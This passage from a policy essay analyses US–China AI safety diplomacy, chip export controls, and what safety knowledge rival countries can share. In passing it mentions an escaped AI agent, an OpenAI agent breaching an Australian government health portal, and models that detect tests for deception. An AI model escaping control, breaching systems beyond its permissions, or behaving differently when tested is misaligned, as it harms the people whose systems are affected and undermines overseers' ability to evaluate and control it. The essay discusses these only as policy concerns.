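This requirement is modest, but it explains why American officials who think verification is impossible see no point in negotiating. Cheating must also be caught early, because the collapse of the agreement would not punish a side that had already won by cheating.

If slowing down unilaterally reduced the risk by more than 5 points, each country would slow down without an agreement. A bigger danger can therefore make governments more cautious, if they believe in it. Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, would put the benefit of slowing down close to zero.

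The example also treats the two countries as equals, which they aren't. If both stop where they are, China stays behind. Suppose Beijing counts that as a loss of 7 points. It would then refuse the agreement even with perfect inspections, because the loss would outweigh the gain of 6. A country that is behind has good reason to want the leader to slow down, but equally good reason to reject a rule that would keep it behind. This may explain why Chan and Remler draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Chan thinks China is more willing to talk because it seems to be falling behind, while Remler thinks its disadvantage makes a negotiated solution less likely.

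An American offer worth more than one point to Beijing would change its answer. The obvious thing to offer is access to chips.

### Export controls as an obstacle and as leverage

Chinese officials see chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back, and they read American safety proposals in that light. Amodei's September essay called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls. Stan, whose headline uses the phrase "Cold War script", reports that China's commerce ministry responded by complaining of "technological hegemony". The Global Times, a state newspaper, turned to three researchers to develop the complaint. One of them, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation but still wants to slow China down and widen the American lead.

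That accurately describes Amodei's position. He would talk to Beijing and keep the controls, because he thinks the lead lets American companies be careful. The two are consistent, but in the example above the follower would have to accept second place and get nothing in return. Zhao thinks Beijing would judge such a plan by both its safety benefits and its effects on competition. He also points out that when the foreign ministry attacked "vicious competition", it was responding to the proposal's framing and took no position on any particular way of slowing down.

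The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames American policy for blocking an international safety regime. It argues that no rules can work worldwide without China, and that American export controls have driven China away and provoked it to restrict rare earths and other critical minerals. The essay recalls that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

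The charge that the export controls prevent agreement is too strong. Washington and Beijing reached the nuclear accord of 2024 and all the agreements of 2026 while the controls were in force, and the understanding on military AI came three days after the Commerce Department tightened them. The controls evidently don't prevent agreements that require no concessions. They may well prevent agreements that require large ones, as the Geneva talks suggest, but no agreement so far has required enough of either side to test this.

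Others see the controls as leverage. The Korea Times reports that Xi wants Washington to loosen its restrictions on advanced chips, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing was trying to head off new ones. An essay in The Cairo Review quotes one version of this view, in which democracies isolate their adversaries until the adversaries are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". The essay expects this to end badly, because Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought that American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough using chips from there.

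Washington could bargain with its chip export controls only if it were prepared to give them up, and it is hard to find anyone there who is offering to trade them for safety rules. Bessent spoke in November of having "the proper chip restrictions" in place. When the administration allowed sales of the H200, it asked for a 25% tariff but no promise about safety. Bessent also admitted to "a paucity of orders" for that chip from China, which he said was trying to build its own supply, so an offer of more H200s would not win much from Beijing. Newer chips might win more, as long as Chinese manufacturers remain "many years behind", as he thinks they are.

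Chatham House doubts that chips give Washington so much bargaining power, since developers keep finding ways to manage with fewer. It also criticizes US policy as erratic. Beijing would give less weight to any offer of relief because the relief might not survive the next vote or the next president.

American negotiators also have reasons for caution. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which China pleads that it is behind and wins concessions, and reports that Washington now thinks earlier agreements on trade and cybersecurity put American companies at a disadvantage. Easing export controls on chips in exchange for a promise that nobody can check would repeat the mistake. Easing them only while China accepts inspections would be much safer, and would turn the controls into leverage. The current controls are a moderate obstacle to cooperation and have not yet led to any.

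### What other countries want

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has urged Washington and Beijing to talk, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Other governments have an interest in the outcome but are not party to the talks. VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. That is more direct evidence that one country's AI can cause trouble in another than the July attack was, and a direct channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia.

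American allies also want Washington to be predictable. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan that supply the chip industry have to plan around American rules that change every year or so. Chatham House wants allies to share the controls, and also advises them to build up AI infrastructure together so that they don't depend on the United States or China.

Britain tried to give more countries a role through the Bletchley summit and the network of national testing institutes that grew out of it. China presented its counterpart, a network of safety organisations, at the Paris summit in February 2025. Testing institutes could keep comparing methods even while Washington and Beijing argue about tariffs. The Cairo Review warned in 2025 that America's focus on containing China might wreck this work. Scott Kennedy of CSIS suspects that a lack of common rules suits Trump and Xi "just fine",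 though it is "not great for much of the world".

### What rivals can safely tell each other

Bessent's plan to compare testing methods poses a practical problem, because explaining how to make AI safer can also help a rival make it stronger. The talks also create an opening for espionage. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, favours them partly because they show where China is vulnerable, which she says Washington must understand before it can "exploit it". Chinese officials presumably see the same opportunity to learn about American weaknesses.

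| Knowledge | How it helps the other side's safety | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that an agent has escaped, with the accounts and addresses it uses | Lets the victim shut it out | Little beyond the embarrassment |
| Lessons from accidents | Others can avoid the same mistake | Little, once the details of the attack are removed |
| General methods for testing for deception | Better tests everywhere | Something about what the tester can't yet detect |
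| The exact test questions | Results that both sides can compare | A developer could train its model to pass them |
| Results on a developer's best model | Shows how urgent the danger is | How far ahead the developer is |
| Training methods that make a model reliable | Fewer misaligned systems | A better product, and a better weapon |
| Unrepaired software flaws that an agent found | Others can repair them | A way to break in |

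The first two rows are the easiest. After the July attack, OpenAI and METR published long accounts of what had gone wrong, including logins that many agents shared, tasks that nobody could complete and an alert that staff did not act on. A Chinese developer can check its own systems for each of these without learning how to train a better model. Developers can share this knowledge without a dialogue if they publish it regularly. Triolo thinks a channel for confidential reports will last only if each side trusts the other to protect what it receives.

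Tests are harder to share, but each side could explain its method and write its own questions. The two countries could also practise on models whose weights are already public. Shanghai AI Laboratory has run its experiments on open models from both countries, and the British and American institutes have examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. If two teams tested the same open model for deception and got different results, they would learn about their tests without revealing anything about their secret models. A test that works on an open model may still fail on a more capable model that detects the test.

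The most useful safety knowledge would be the hardest to agree to share. If an American company discovered how to train a model that reliably does what its developer intends, sharing the method would make a Chinese developer much less likely to lose control of a system, which would make Americans safer too. But such a model would also be easier to sell and easier for an army to trust, and the developer could build the next one faster because its staff would spend less time on faults. If the method reduced the Chinese developer's risk of losing control from 10% to 2% but brought it three months closer to the American frontier, someone who feared misalignment most would share it, while someone who feared a Chinese victory most would keep it secret and accept the 10% risk.
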